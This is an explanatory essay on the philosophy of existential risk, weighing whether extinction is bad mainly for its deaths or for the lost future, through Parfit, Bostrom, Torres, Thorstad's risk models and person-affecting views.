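# Is preventing existential risk mainly about preventing human suffering and death?

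## What does it mean to say existential risk is not mainly about suffering and death?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity prematurely or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts are the usual examples. Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, but most of the discussion has been about extinction. Nearly everyone agrees that the deaths of billions of people would be terrible. Philosophers disagree about whether the worst part of the catastrophe would be those deaths and the suffering that came with them, or the loss of what the future could have held.

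### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to weigh three possible outcomes against one another:

1. the world stays at peace;
2. nuclear war breaks out and 99% of all people die;
3. nuclear war breaks out and everyone dies, the full 100%.

The 99% war is worse than peace, and the 100% war is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, and psychologists have since tested this guess in surveys. Parfit himself thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was "very much greater".

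Counting only deaths leads to the opposite conclusion. With about eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and the 100% war would kill only 80 million more. Anyone who agrees with Parfit must therefore be counting something besides deaths. Parfit was counting the rest of history. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could continue that history.

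A little algebra shows how bad the loss of the future would have to be for Parfit's ranking to hold. Suppose that every death, together with the suffering around it, is equally bad, and that the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild, so that the long-run future loses nothing. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *d* the badness of one death, and *L* the badness of there being nobody afterwards. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then 0.99*Nd*, and the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war is 0.01*Nd* + *L*. The second difference is greater only if *L* exceeds 0.98*Nd*. Parfit's ranking therefore implies that having nobody afterwards is worse than the deaths of 98% of everyone alive. His claim that the second difference is "very much greater" requires an *L* far above that threshold.

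Parfit thought that two different groups would accept a large *L*. Classical utilitarians would accept it because extinction would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just world community. They would accept it because the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries. Both groups therefore see the future as the main thing at stake, but they value different things in it.

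### Two strengths of the claim

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013), a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out that the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. An existential catastrophe would show very clearly, but he thought it would be especially bad because of the future it destroyed rather than the plunge in population. He wrote of existential catastrophes that "their significance lies primarily in the fact that they would destroy the future", and quoted Parfit's three outcomes in support.

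In making this argument, Bostrom explicitly assumed that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. He called this a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and did not try to show that the class was right. By his definition, an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, though he expected most would be.

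Beckstead, Singer and Wage, writing for a general audience, went further. They wrote that the painful deaths of billions would be one very bad thing about human extinction, but "by far, not the worst thing" about it. The worst thing would be that there were no future generations. Many scientists believe that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, about 70,000 years ago, brought our ancestors close to extinction. If it had killed them all, some 3,000 generations and 100 billion people, including everyone alive today, would never have lived. They find it plausible to call the death and suffering of that time "trivial" compared with the loss of those lives and of everything people have achieved since.

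The deaths could be far from trivial even if extinction is bad primarily because of the lost future. For example, Bostrom's sentence would be true if the lost future made up only 60% of the badness. The proportion depends partly on estimates of how many people the future could hold, and partly on whether people who never come to exist count at all.

### Going extinct and being extinct

In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Going extinct is the process of dying out, while being extinct is the lasting state in which no humans exist. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, since a person may dread either without dreading the other.

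Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. One is thinking only of the horrific suffering and the roughly eight billion lives cut short. The other is also thinking of the vast number of people who would now never exist, and may regard that as the worst part by far. Someone who heard only their yes-or-no answers would not know that they disagree.

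Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time, even if humanity survives. The key difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, and he asks why that should matter so much. Being extinct involves no pain and leaves nobody to regret it. If it is bad, it is bad by comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen therefore compares possible histories that share the same past but differ in whether humans have died out by some chosen date. The result depends on how well things would go if humans survived, which optimists and pessimists can disagree about.

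Torres sorts the possible positions into three families by whether and how the death of the last person changes how bad a catastrophe is.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct causes suffering or early death, so *L* in the notation above is zero. The badness rises with each death and levels off once nobody is left to die or suffer. Extinction may still be the worst catastrophe possible, since no other could kill so many, but it is not a different kind of evil.

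On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad in itself or for what it prevents, over and above the harm of dying out, so the badness jumps and *L* is greater than zero. Parfit, Bostrom, and Beckstead and his co-authors all hold views of this kind, with very large jumps. A person could also hold a further-loss view with a small jump, thinking the end of music and science a real pity but a lesser evil than eight billion deaths. That person would disagree with the equivalence theorist but still say that existential risk is mainly about suffering and death.

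On a pro-extinctionist view, things get better once everyone is gone, and *L* is negative. The South African philosopher David Benatar, whom Mogensen quotes, wrote that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". Other writers reach a similar conclusion because of the harm humans do to animals and the living world. Pro-extinctionists usually reject killing as a means to extinction. Benatar proposes that people stop having children.

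Extinction without suffering or early death is a better test of these views than a violent catastrophe, which almost everyone would condemn. Suppose everyone on Earth decides, without pressure or deceit, not to have children. They all live full, comfortable lives, and about 120 years later the last person dies peacefully of old age.

Equivalence theorists find nothing bad in this case, since nobody has suffered or died early. Pro-extinctionists welcome it as the right way to go extinct. Further-loss theorists think something has gone wrong, perhaps enormously, even though no individual has a complaint. Sidgwick was describing a case like this, a universal refusal to have children, when he wrote of "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though Parfit borrows the phrase for the destruction of mankind.

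A painless death for everyone at midnight tonight would not separate the two views in the same way, because it would cut lives short, and most equivalence theorists count that as a harm. The case in which people stop having children has to assume that the last generation escapes the hardships it would likely face with nobody younger to nurse it or keep the power on. A further-loss theorist can call the outcome bad without accusing anyone of acting wrongly, since people may be entitled to decide for themselves whether to have children, whatever the consequences for the species.

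### Some terms from the theory of value

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. How people judge the childless world mostly follows from their axiology, and four terms recur.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being, summed over everyone who ever lives. Adding one contented hermit whom nobody ever meets would therefore make the world better, if nothing else changed. The well-being of future generations counts in the same way.

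On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters morally only through how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. A couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy therefore make nothing worse, because their decision is worse for nobody. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract published by Queen's University, repeats the usual slogan that we have reason "to make people happy, not to make happy people". People who think this normally hold an equivalence view of extinction, since being extinct affects no one.

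On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one. Parfit's example is a policy of using up resources now at the cost of a lower quality of life in the distant future. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually the people living with its effects would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, they have no grounds to wish their ancestors had used less. Parfit still thought the effects were clearly bad, but admitted he had not found the principle that would explain why. The total view is one of several impersonal views.

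Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake and not for what it produces. An old cathedral may have final value if there would be reason to keep it standing even if no one would ever visit it again. James Fanciullo discusses philosophers who think that humanity itself has final value, and that responding properly to this value requires a disposition to ensure humanity's survival. Their reason for preventing extinction does not rest only on how happy future people would be, so it can support a further-loss view without relying on the total view.

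### Three senses of "primarily"

Bostrom's "primarily" is ambiguous. It may mean that the lost future is the largest part of what makes an existential catastrophe bad, that it is the best reason to act against existential risk, or that the future is what motivates people who work on the problem. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

How bad an outcome is may not determine how strong our reason to prevent it is, because other things may also bear on what we ought to do. Mogensen assumes that the value of outcomes has some bearing on our duties, but explicitly leaves open whether anything else does. A health minister might believe that the lost future would be the worst part of an extinction-level pandemic and still think that her first duty is to the patients in her own country. Conversely, someone who gives no weight to unborn generations may think eight billion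 deaths are reason enough to spend heavily on prevention.

Some authors move almost directly from how bad a catastrophe would be to how much priority preventing it deserves. Beckstead and colleagues measure how bad a risk is by multiplying the probability of the outcome by how bad the outcome would be, so a larger loss makes even a small reduction in probability more valuable. Bostrom's practical rule, which he named maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He offered it only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and granted that there are other moral ends. According to Torres, a person who thinks the main harm lies in being extinct will tend, when setting budgets, to put preventing extinction-level disasters well ahead of preventing disasters that humanity would survive.

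In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book of the same name, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says that the "most obvious" reasons for concern about existential risk are about what a catastrophe would do to the people alive when it struck. He adds that the long-term future motivates him most. Even so, he is not fond of the argument that multiplies a tiny chance of extinction by an immense number of future people. It always seemed to him "a bit like a trick", though he could not identify the faulty step, and he says people in the humanities can find it alarming.

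Partly for that reason Ord's book sets out several grounds for concern, drawn from different moral traditions. He thinks that a reader who accepts any one of them has reason to care. He does not claim that they are equally weighty, and pro-extinctionists would dispute most of them. In outline they are:

- The present: in almost any realistic scenario, the people alive at the time would have their lives cut short and would witness the downfall of everything they cared about.
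- The future: humanity would lose everything it could have become over millions of years or longer.
- The past: we hold an inheritance built up by some 10,000 generations, and we would be the first of them to fail to pass it on.
- Civilisational virtue: a species that stakes its whole future on short-term interests is imprudent and impatient, like a reckless adolescent, even if its luck holds.
- Cosmic significance: the Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, or with intelligent life, in which case something exceptionally rare would be gone for good.

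## How large is the loss of the future compared with the deaths?

Parfit's ranking holds only if having nobody afterwards is worse than the deaths of 98% of everyone alive. Most people who think it is far worse than that rely on the total view. Their argument has four premises:

1. Future people would have lives worth living.
2. A future life counts for as much as a present one.
3. The value of lives adds up.
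4. If humanity avoids catastrophe, there could be a very large number of future people.

If all four are true, extinction would destroy far more value than the deaths of the people then alive. Person-affecting theorists reject the argument because they deny that creating a happy person makes the world better. Pessimists doubt that future lives would be good. For everyone else, the size of the loss depends on how many future people there would be and how much each counts.

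### How many people could there be?

The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), writing about nuclear winter, made an early estimate of how many future people human extinction would prevent. He objected to some commentators' view that killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million people, because it left out the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, roughly the span of a successful species. That allows 100,000 successive lifetimes, or some 500 trillion people still to come.

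In his 2013 paper, Bostrom assumed a smaller population and a longer future. A population of one billion living on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years, would add up to 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. He regarded this as conservative because it left out space settlement and minds running on computers. For a future populated mainly by simulated minds, he gave a figure of 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years (years as those minds would experience them), equivalent to 10⁵² lives of 100 years.

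An older calculation, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), shows where numbers of this size come from. It assumes that our local supercluster of galaxies contains 10¹³ stars, that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Dividing the total computing power by the needs of one brain gives 10³⁸ minds running at once. Assuming ten billion biological people per star instead gives 10²³ people. The larger number depends on engineering that nobody has attempted, and on the assumption that a simulated brain would have experiences.

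Other estimates vary just as widely. Toby Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, cites a 2014 book in which Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10³⁵ human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ if digital persons are included. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a range of scenarios from Newberry. The smallest has 10¹⁴ lives, with ten billion people living on Earth in each century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts. The largest has 10⁴⁵, with digital minds filling the Milky Way.

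### Parfit's comparison in lives

Counted in deaths, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars.

If we also count lives that never begin, and again assume that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild with no loss to the long-run future, the loss from that war is still 7.92 billion lives. Killing the last 1% ends 80 million lives and prevents all the lives that would have come later. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, this second loss is about 1.3 million times the first.

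| Estimate | Main assumptions | Future lives | Further loss from killing the last 1%, as a multiple of 7.92 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth only | 10 billion lives per century for 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 13,000 |
| Sagan | About 5 billion people for 10 million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 63,000 |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1.3 million |
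| Greaves and MacAskill, Solar System | 10¹⁹ lives per century for 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Bostrom, simulated minds | Minds run mainly on computers | 10⁵² | 1.3 × 10⁴² |

This comparison treats a premature death and a missing life as equally bad, which many people would dispute. But on Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, even if a death, with the suffering around it, were 1,000 times as bad as the absence of a happy life, killing the last 1% of people would still be over 1,200 times as bad as killing the first 99%. A death would have to be about 1.3 million times as bad as a missing life to reverse the ranking.

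Parfit's ranking does not depend on numbers like these. With equal weights, a future of just 7.84 billion more lives would make the second loss greater than the first. His stronger claim, that it is "very much greater", requires a much longer or more populous future.

All of these estimates describe how many people could live, and demographers' forecasts are far lower. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites a projection by the population researchers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, below the level that keeps a population steady, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. At 1.8, the total is still about 30 billion.

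If the future held 30 billion lives, killing the last 1% of people would be nearly four times as bad as killing the first 99%, provided the survivors repopulated the Earth. Low fertility makes that doubtful. If the surviving 1% also had too few children to replace themselves, they would have about 1% as many descendants, or 300 million instead of 30 billion. A war that killed 99% of people would then also destroy 99% of the future, and killing the first 99% would again be 99 times as bad as killing the last 1%, contrary to Parfit's view. Thorstad reports a related point from economists, that wars and famines that humanity survives may reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction.

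Fertility may recover. Groups with large families could become a greater share of the population, or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, since fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and washing machines and shorter working hours have not reversed the trend so far. But the global rate was over five births per woman as recently as 1965, which is a reason not to be very confident that today's rate will last for many centuries.

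Greaves and MacAskill add that the expected number of future people is an average weighted by probability, so unlikely futures with very many people can dominate it. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number, whereas including a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies their Earth-only figure by 100.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

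Bostrom used his figure of 10¹⁶ lives to value very small reductions in risk. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million, lives in expectation. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, it would be worth 80 lives.

Thorstad objects that the multiplication is misleading because it treats preventing one catastrophe as if it secured all 10¹⁶ lives. People who escape one existential risk this century may succumb to another in the next. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, the risk would have to average no more than about two in a million per century. Many of the people most worried about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone. A reduction in risk that looks tiny over the whole future would therefore require the average risk per century to be about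 100,000 times lower than they think it is now. People alive today may affect the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but probably not a million centuries from now.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out the consequences with a simple model. An earlier paper of his, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), credits Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski with the model it extends. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of catastrophe, and every catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The probability of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

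*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth four centuries like the present one if existential risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v* for the century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future after it, a total of *v*/*r*. The expected gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

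In this calculation, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

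Reducing risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. In Bostrom's Earth-only scenario each century contains a billion lives, so at a 20% risk his reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹/0.2, or 50 lives. The expected future shrinks from 10¹⁶ lives to four billion, which is too few to support even Parfit's ranking. Someone who thinks every century carries a 20% risk therefore cannot use 10¹⁶ lives as the expected loss.

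The model holds the value of each century constant, but later centuries could have more people living better lives, so Thorstad also tries several kinds of growth. If value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth 100 times the present one, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* if the risk is 20% per century and about 50,000*v* if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the figures are 60.5*v* and 75 million *v*. Growth can therefore make reducing the risk enormously valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low.

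The speed of space settlement also matters. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that expands at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that reducing extinction risk did more good than spending on global health as long as the later risk was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changed one assumption, so that colonists spent 1,000 years building up each new planet before moving on, and the threshold fell to about 0.15%.

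### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is currently high expect it to fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Sagan's. According to this hypothesis, a civilisation passes through a dangerous period when its technology has outgrown its wisdom, and becomes much safer if it survives.

Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and *s* in every century after that. A future that starts at the safer level is worth *V* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is now worth

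*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*V*.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period and is never more than *fv*. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results for removing 10% of this century's risk when the risk in each dangerous century is 20%.

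| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

In the simple model, the same action is worth 0.1*v*. It can be worth over 1,000 times as much if the dangerous period is short and very low risk follows. Nearly all of that advantage disappears if the danger lasts 50 centuries, because humanity would have only about a one in 70,000 chance of surviving them. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may as well enjoy the time they have.

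Defenders of the hypothesis need a reason to expect such a large and early fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds their accounts short on detail, and thinks the specific improvements they might have in mind would reduce risk too little. One example is greater international unity. A country with 5% of the world's population would protect 20 times as many people if it acted on behalf of everyone, so it might take existential risk 20 times as seriously. That would help, but he thinks the hypothesis requires a change orders of magnitude larger.

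Thorstad considers the argument from economic growth one of the best. As people become richer, they gain less from additional consumption and have more to lose, so they have reason to spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, the risk rises and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists have proposed for pollution and income.

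Thorstad raises several doubts about Aschenbrenner's model. It treats consumption as the source of risk, but the dangers that worry most pessimists, such as engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but each country has an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others.

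Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A Martian colony might not survive a hostile superintelligence or a pathogen that terrorists could carry there, and the distances between stars would offer protection only after many millennia. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could help a single authority control all these risks. This is a substantial omission, because few other proposed mechanisms could work quickly.

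Critics answer that the time of perils hypothesis can matter even if it is improbable. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century. If that scenario is true, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth about 16,000*v*, or 160*v* after multiplying by 1%. The simple model's 0.1*v* adds almost nothing to the average, however likely that model is. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, complains that academic critics give too little weight to this uncertainty between models. In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson also finds the philosopher Richard Chappell's published reply to Thorstad persuasive.

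In an online discussion, Thorstad responded that this uncertainty might still lower the value of reducing risk by three to ten orders of magnitude, leaving much less room for other doubts. He also thinks it matters which version of the hypothesis is given the small probability. If the risk fell from 20% by four orders of magnitude after two centuries, removing 10% of this century's risk would be worth about 800*v*. At a probability of one in 100,000, that adds only 0.008*v* to the expected value, less than the simple model does. The disagreement is therefore about whether a steep and lasting fall in risk should be given a probability closer to 1% or to one in 100,000, and neither side has much evidence to settle it.

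### Discounting and diminishing value

Economists routinely give future benefits less weight than present ones. If the reason is that the benefits may never arrive, the total view already accounts for this by multiplying values by probabilities. A catastrophe risk of 20% per century has the same effect as discounting at about 0.22% a year. Thorstad therefore suggests that opponents of longtermism, the view that the far future should be a leading concern now, could rely on high risk without discounting the future for any other reason.

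Pure time preference, which gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later, is more controversial. At a rate of 1% a year, the entire future of a steady population counts for no more than 100 years of that population today. With eight billion people and lifespans of 100 years, that is about eight billion lives, so the lost future and the deaths would be roughly equally bad.

But the same rate makes one death today worse than 20,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. Wilkinson lists Sidgwick, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have defended impartiality between times. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley likewise hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens.

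Bostrom thought his argument would still hold with some time discounting, and it does if the rate is low enough. At 0.001% a year, the future of a steady population of one billion would be equivalent to 10¹² lives, over 100 times the deaths in the 99% war.

Additional lives might also be worth less and less. If the future is valuable partly for its variety, for example, the trillionth life may add less variety than the billionth. Suppose that each billion lives counts for 10% less than the billion before. The total could then never exceed the value of ten billion lives at full weight, however long humanity lasted. Killing the last 1% would still be slightly worse than killing the first 99%, but nowhere near a million times worse.

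Bostrom replied that the argument works as long as a significant part of the value keeps adding up. In this example, if just 1% of each life's value did not diminish, 10¹⁶ lives would contribute as much as 10¹⁴ lives at full value, and the future would dominate again. To avoid this conclusion, someone has to believe that nearly all of a life's value diminishes as the number of other lives grows. That is hard to accept for happiness or pain, which seem to matter just as much to the person feeling them however many others have lived.

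### Tiny chances of enormous values

Suppose a donor can either save a million lives for certain or buy a 10⁻³⁰ chance of bringing about 10⁵² happy simulated lives. The gamble has an expected value of 10²² lives, so a donor who maximises expected value must take it, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call this kind of conclusion fanaticism, and many see it as evidence that multiplying probabilities by values is a mistake when the probabilities are extremely small.

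*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from an official limit on acceptable risk from dangerous activities and calculates how improbable the destruction of the Earth would have to be to meet an equivalent standard. If future generations are included, the probability has to be far below 10⁻²² a year. The paper acknowledges that such a strict limit is controversial.

The objection has less force when the risk is large. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and a society can take precautions against a risk that large without holding any unusual view about small probabilities. The objection applies more clearly to an individual donor, who can change the risk only very slightly, and to asteroids, since the chance that one at least ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million.

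Greaves and MacAskill share some of the concern. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected future, so speculative scenarios can easily determine the whole estimate. They settle on 10²⁴ lives as their main figure but also test their case with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest figure does not require space travel or digital minds. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper, a 0.1% chance of ten billion lives per century for a billion years is enough to reach it.

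"The Case for Strong Longtermism" compares two ways of reducing existential risk with insecticide-treated bednets, which save about 0.025 lives for every $100. If there are 10¹⁸ future lives, it estimates that $100 would save the equivalent of 0.3 lives if spent on detecting the remaining large asteroids and 200 if spent on preventing pandemics. If there are 10¹⁴, the estimates fall to 0.00003 and 0.02, both lower than the figure for bednets.

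Work on the safety of advanced AI is the only option that still does better, at 100 lives per $100. That figure assumes that there is a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would avert 1% of such cases. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. Their case therefore does not require galactic civilisations, but without them it depends heavily on expert judgement about a single risk.

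### Could gains to the living make up for the loss?

Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that extinction is bad only because of the future well-being it prevents and any harm it does to the living. He thinks large enough benefits to the living could outweigh the lost well-being. He imagines a pill that would raise everyone alive to the highest possible level of flourishing but also make them infertile. Everyone agrees to take it and lives a wonderful life, and humanity dies out peacefully. If the alternative was a few more centuries of ordinary life, Da Silva thinks taking the pill could well be better. He argues that the total view can support this conclusion, as can views based on average well-being or human excellence.

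The philosopher Larry Temkin had reached the opposite conclusion about a similar pill that would give everyone a wonderful life of 120 years. He thought taking it would be terrible if it led to human extinction, even if every person who ever lived was better off. Da Silva suspects that people would feel differently if the benefits were large enough.

To make up for 10¹⁶ lost lives, each of today's eight billion people would need as much well-being as 1.25 million ordinary lives. Da Silva concedes that human bodies and minds probably could not enjoy enough to offset even millions of years of future life. He therefore imagines a pill that takes people beyond human limits and gives each of them more well-being than hundreds of people now have in long lives. If each person got 300 lives' worth, the total would equal about 30,000 years of a population the size of today's, which is a tiny fraction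 of a billion years.

Da Silva still shows that, on the total view, the loss of the future is finite, so large enough benefits could outweigh it. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would bring no such benefits. He also doesn't give the present generation any special claim to the benefits. In another of his cases, the salesman has only a diluted pill, which would raise everyone to the level of the best life anyone now lives. He could bring the full-strength pill to a later generation, but taking the diluted one now would end humanity before that generation was born. Da Silva concludes that people should refuse the diluted pill.

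## Could suffering and death be all that is bad about extinction?

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives make extinction worse only if something is lost when a happy person never comes to exist. Equivalence theorists think nothing is lost. *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017) describes a case that makes it easy to see their point. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died.

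Parfit thought the absence of future people would probably make this outcome very much worse. But he could see why an optimist, who thinks most lives well worth living, might disagree, since everybody had a long life of their own choosing and nobody is left for whom the empty future is worse. The optimist relies on the principle that one outcome cannot be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. Parfit thought this principle was deeply mistaken, but not obviously so. If the principle is true, then *L*, the badness of there being nobody afterwards, is zero.

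### Making people happy

The philosopher Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, defended a version of this idea against a common objection to utilitarianism. The objection is that utilitarians must have as many children as possible, so long as each child would be more happy than miserable. Narveson replied that the classical utilitarians wanted everyone who exists to be as happy as possible, which doesn't imply anything about how many people there should be.

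Narveson imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. A city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. If 1,000 Fervians have a happiness of 1 each and 1,000 Martians have a happiness of 2 each, the average will rise from 1 to 1.5. But no Fervian will be any happier, and Narveson thought the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. He believed that people commit the same fallacy when they say that having a happy child increases the general happiness. The child is not happier than before, because the child did not exist before. The parents may be happier, and Narveson counted such effects, but as a different reason for having the child.

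He compared this to promising. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many promises as we can so that we can keep them. In the same way, we have duties to the people who exist, but no duty to create people so that we can do them good.

People can break the duty not to inflict misery only if someone exists to suffer it. A couple who knowingly have a child with a lifelong painful disease inflict misery on that child, but if a couple decide not to have a happy child, there is no one they have failed. Narveson therefore thought people could have a duty, for the child's sake, not to have a child, but never a duty to have one. Decades later, he said his main point had been that utilitarianism requires us to make people happy, but not to create happy people.

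Narveson's fellow utilitarian J. J. C. Smart was not persuaded. He preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with only a million, equally happy. Narveson called this preference a matter of taste. His argument shows that a person can care a great deal about how well people's lives go without wanting more people to exist. But Smart also cared about how much happiness there was, and it is hard to see why the Fervian example should make him stop.

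### A contractualist argument

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming utilitarianism. She relied on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, according to which an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon held that the grounds for rejecting a principle must be reasons that some individual has, and cannot appeal to impersonal values. A villager could reject a principle that lets a factory poison her well on the grounds that she would fall ill, but not merely on the grounds that the world would be poorer with one fewer species of orchid.

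Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

1. It would prevent millions of people from being born.
2. Rational life and civilisation would be lost.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. People would suffer various psychological traumas.

Finneron-Burns rejects the appeal to unborn people because she thinks no one could object on their behalf. Suppose a principle permits us not to create a certain person. To reject it for that person's sake, we would have to identify a burden they would bear if we followed it. But if we follow it, they never exist and so bear no burden. Wronging someone means failing to take their interests into account, and she thinks only people who did, do or will exist can have interests at stake. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

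The loss of rational life and civilisation does not count as a reason against extinction because it is an impersonal loss. If the thought of it makes living people miserable, their misery counts, but as psychological trauma. The only reasons left are pain, death and trauma, which are burdens on actual people.

On Finneron-Burns's view, an extinction is wrong because of what it does to people against their will. Secretly sterilising everyone would be wrong because people who wanted children would have a serious complaint. A government that ignored an approaching asteroid would wrong the people it left to die. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, the extinction would not be wrong.

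Her argument is about which acts are wrong, whereas *L* measures how bad an outcome is. A contractualist could accept her argument and still think extinction a great pity from an impersonal point of view. Narveson's argument also applies to outcomes, because he thought a smaller population was no worse unless somebody was less happy.

### The last generation

Torres accepts an equivalence view, with some qualifications, and thinks that ordinary ideas about suffering and killing are enough to explain why the death of everyone would be terrible. Torres still takes the scale of that loss seriously. People find it hard to feel the difference between very large numbers of deaths, so Torres suggests breaking them into smaller groups. A war that kills a million people can be thought of as ten groups of 100,000 deaths. The death of everyone now alive would be 80,000 such groups.

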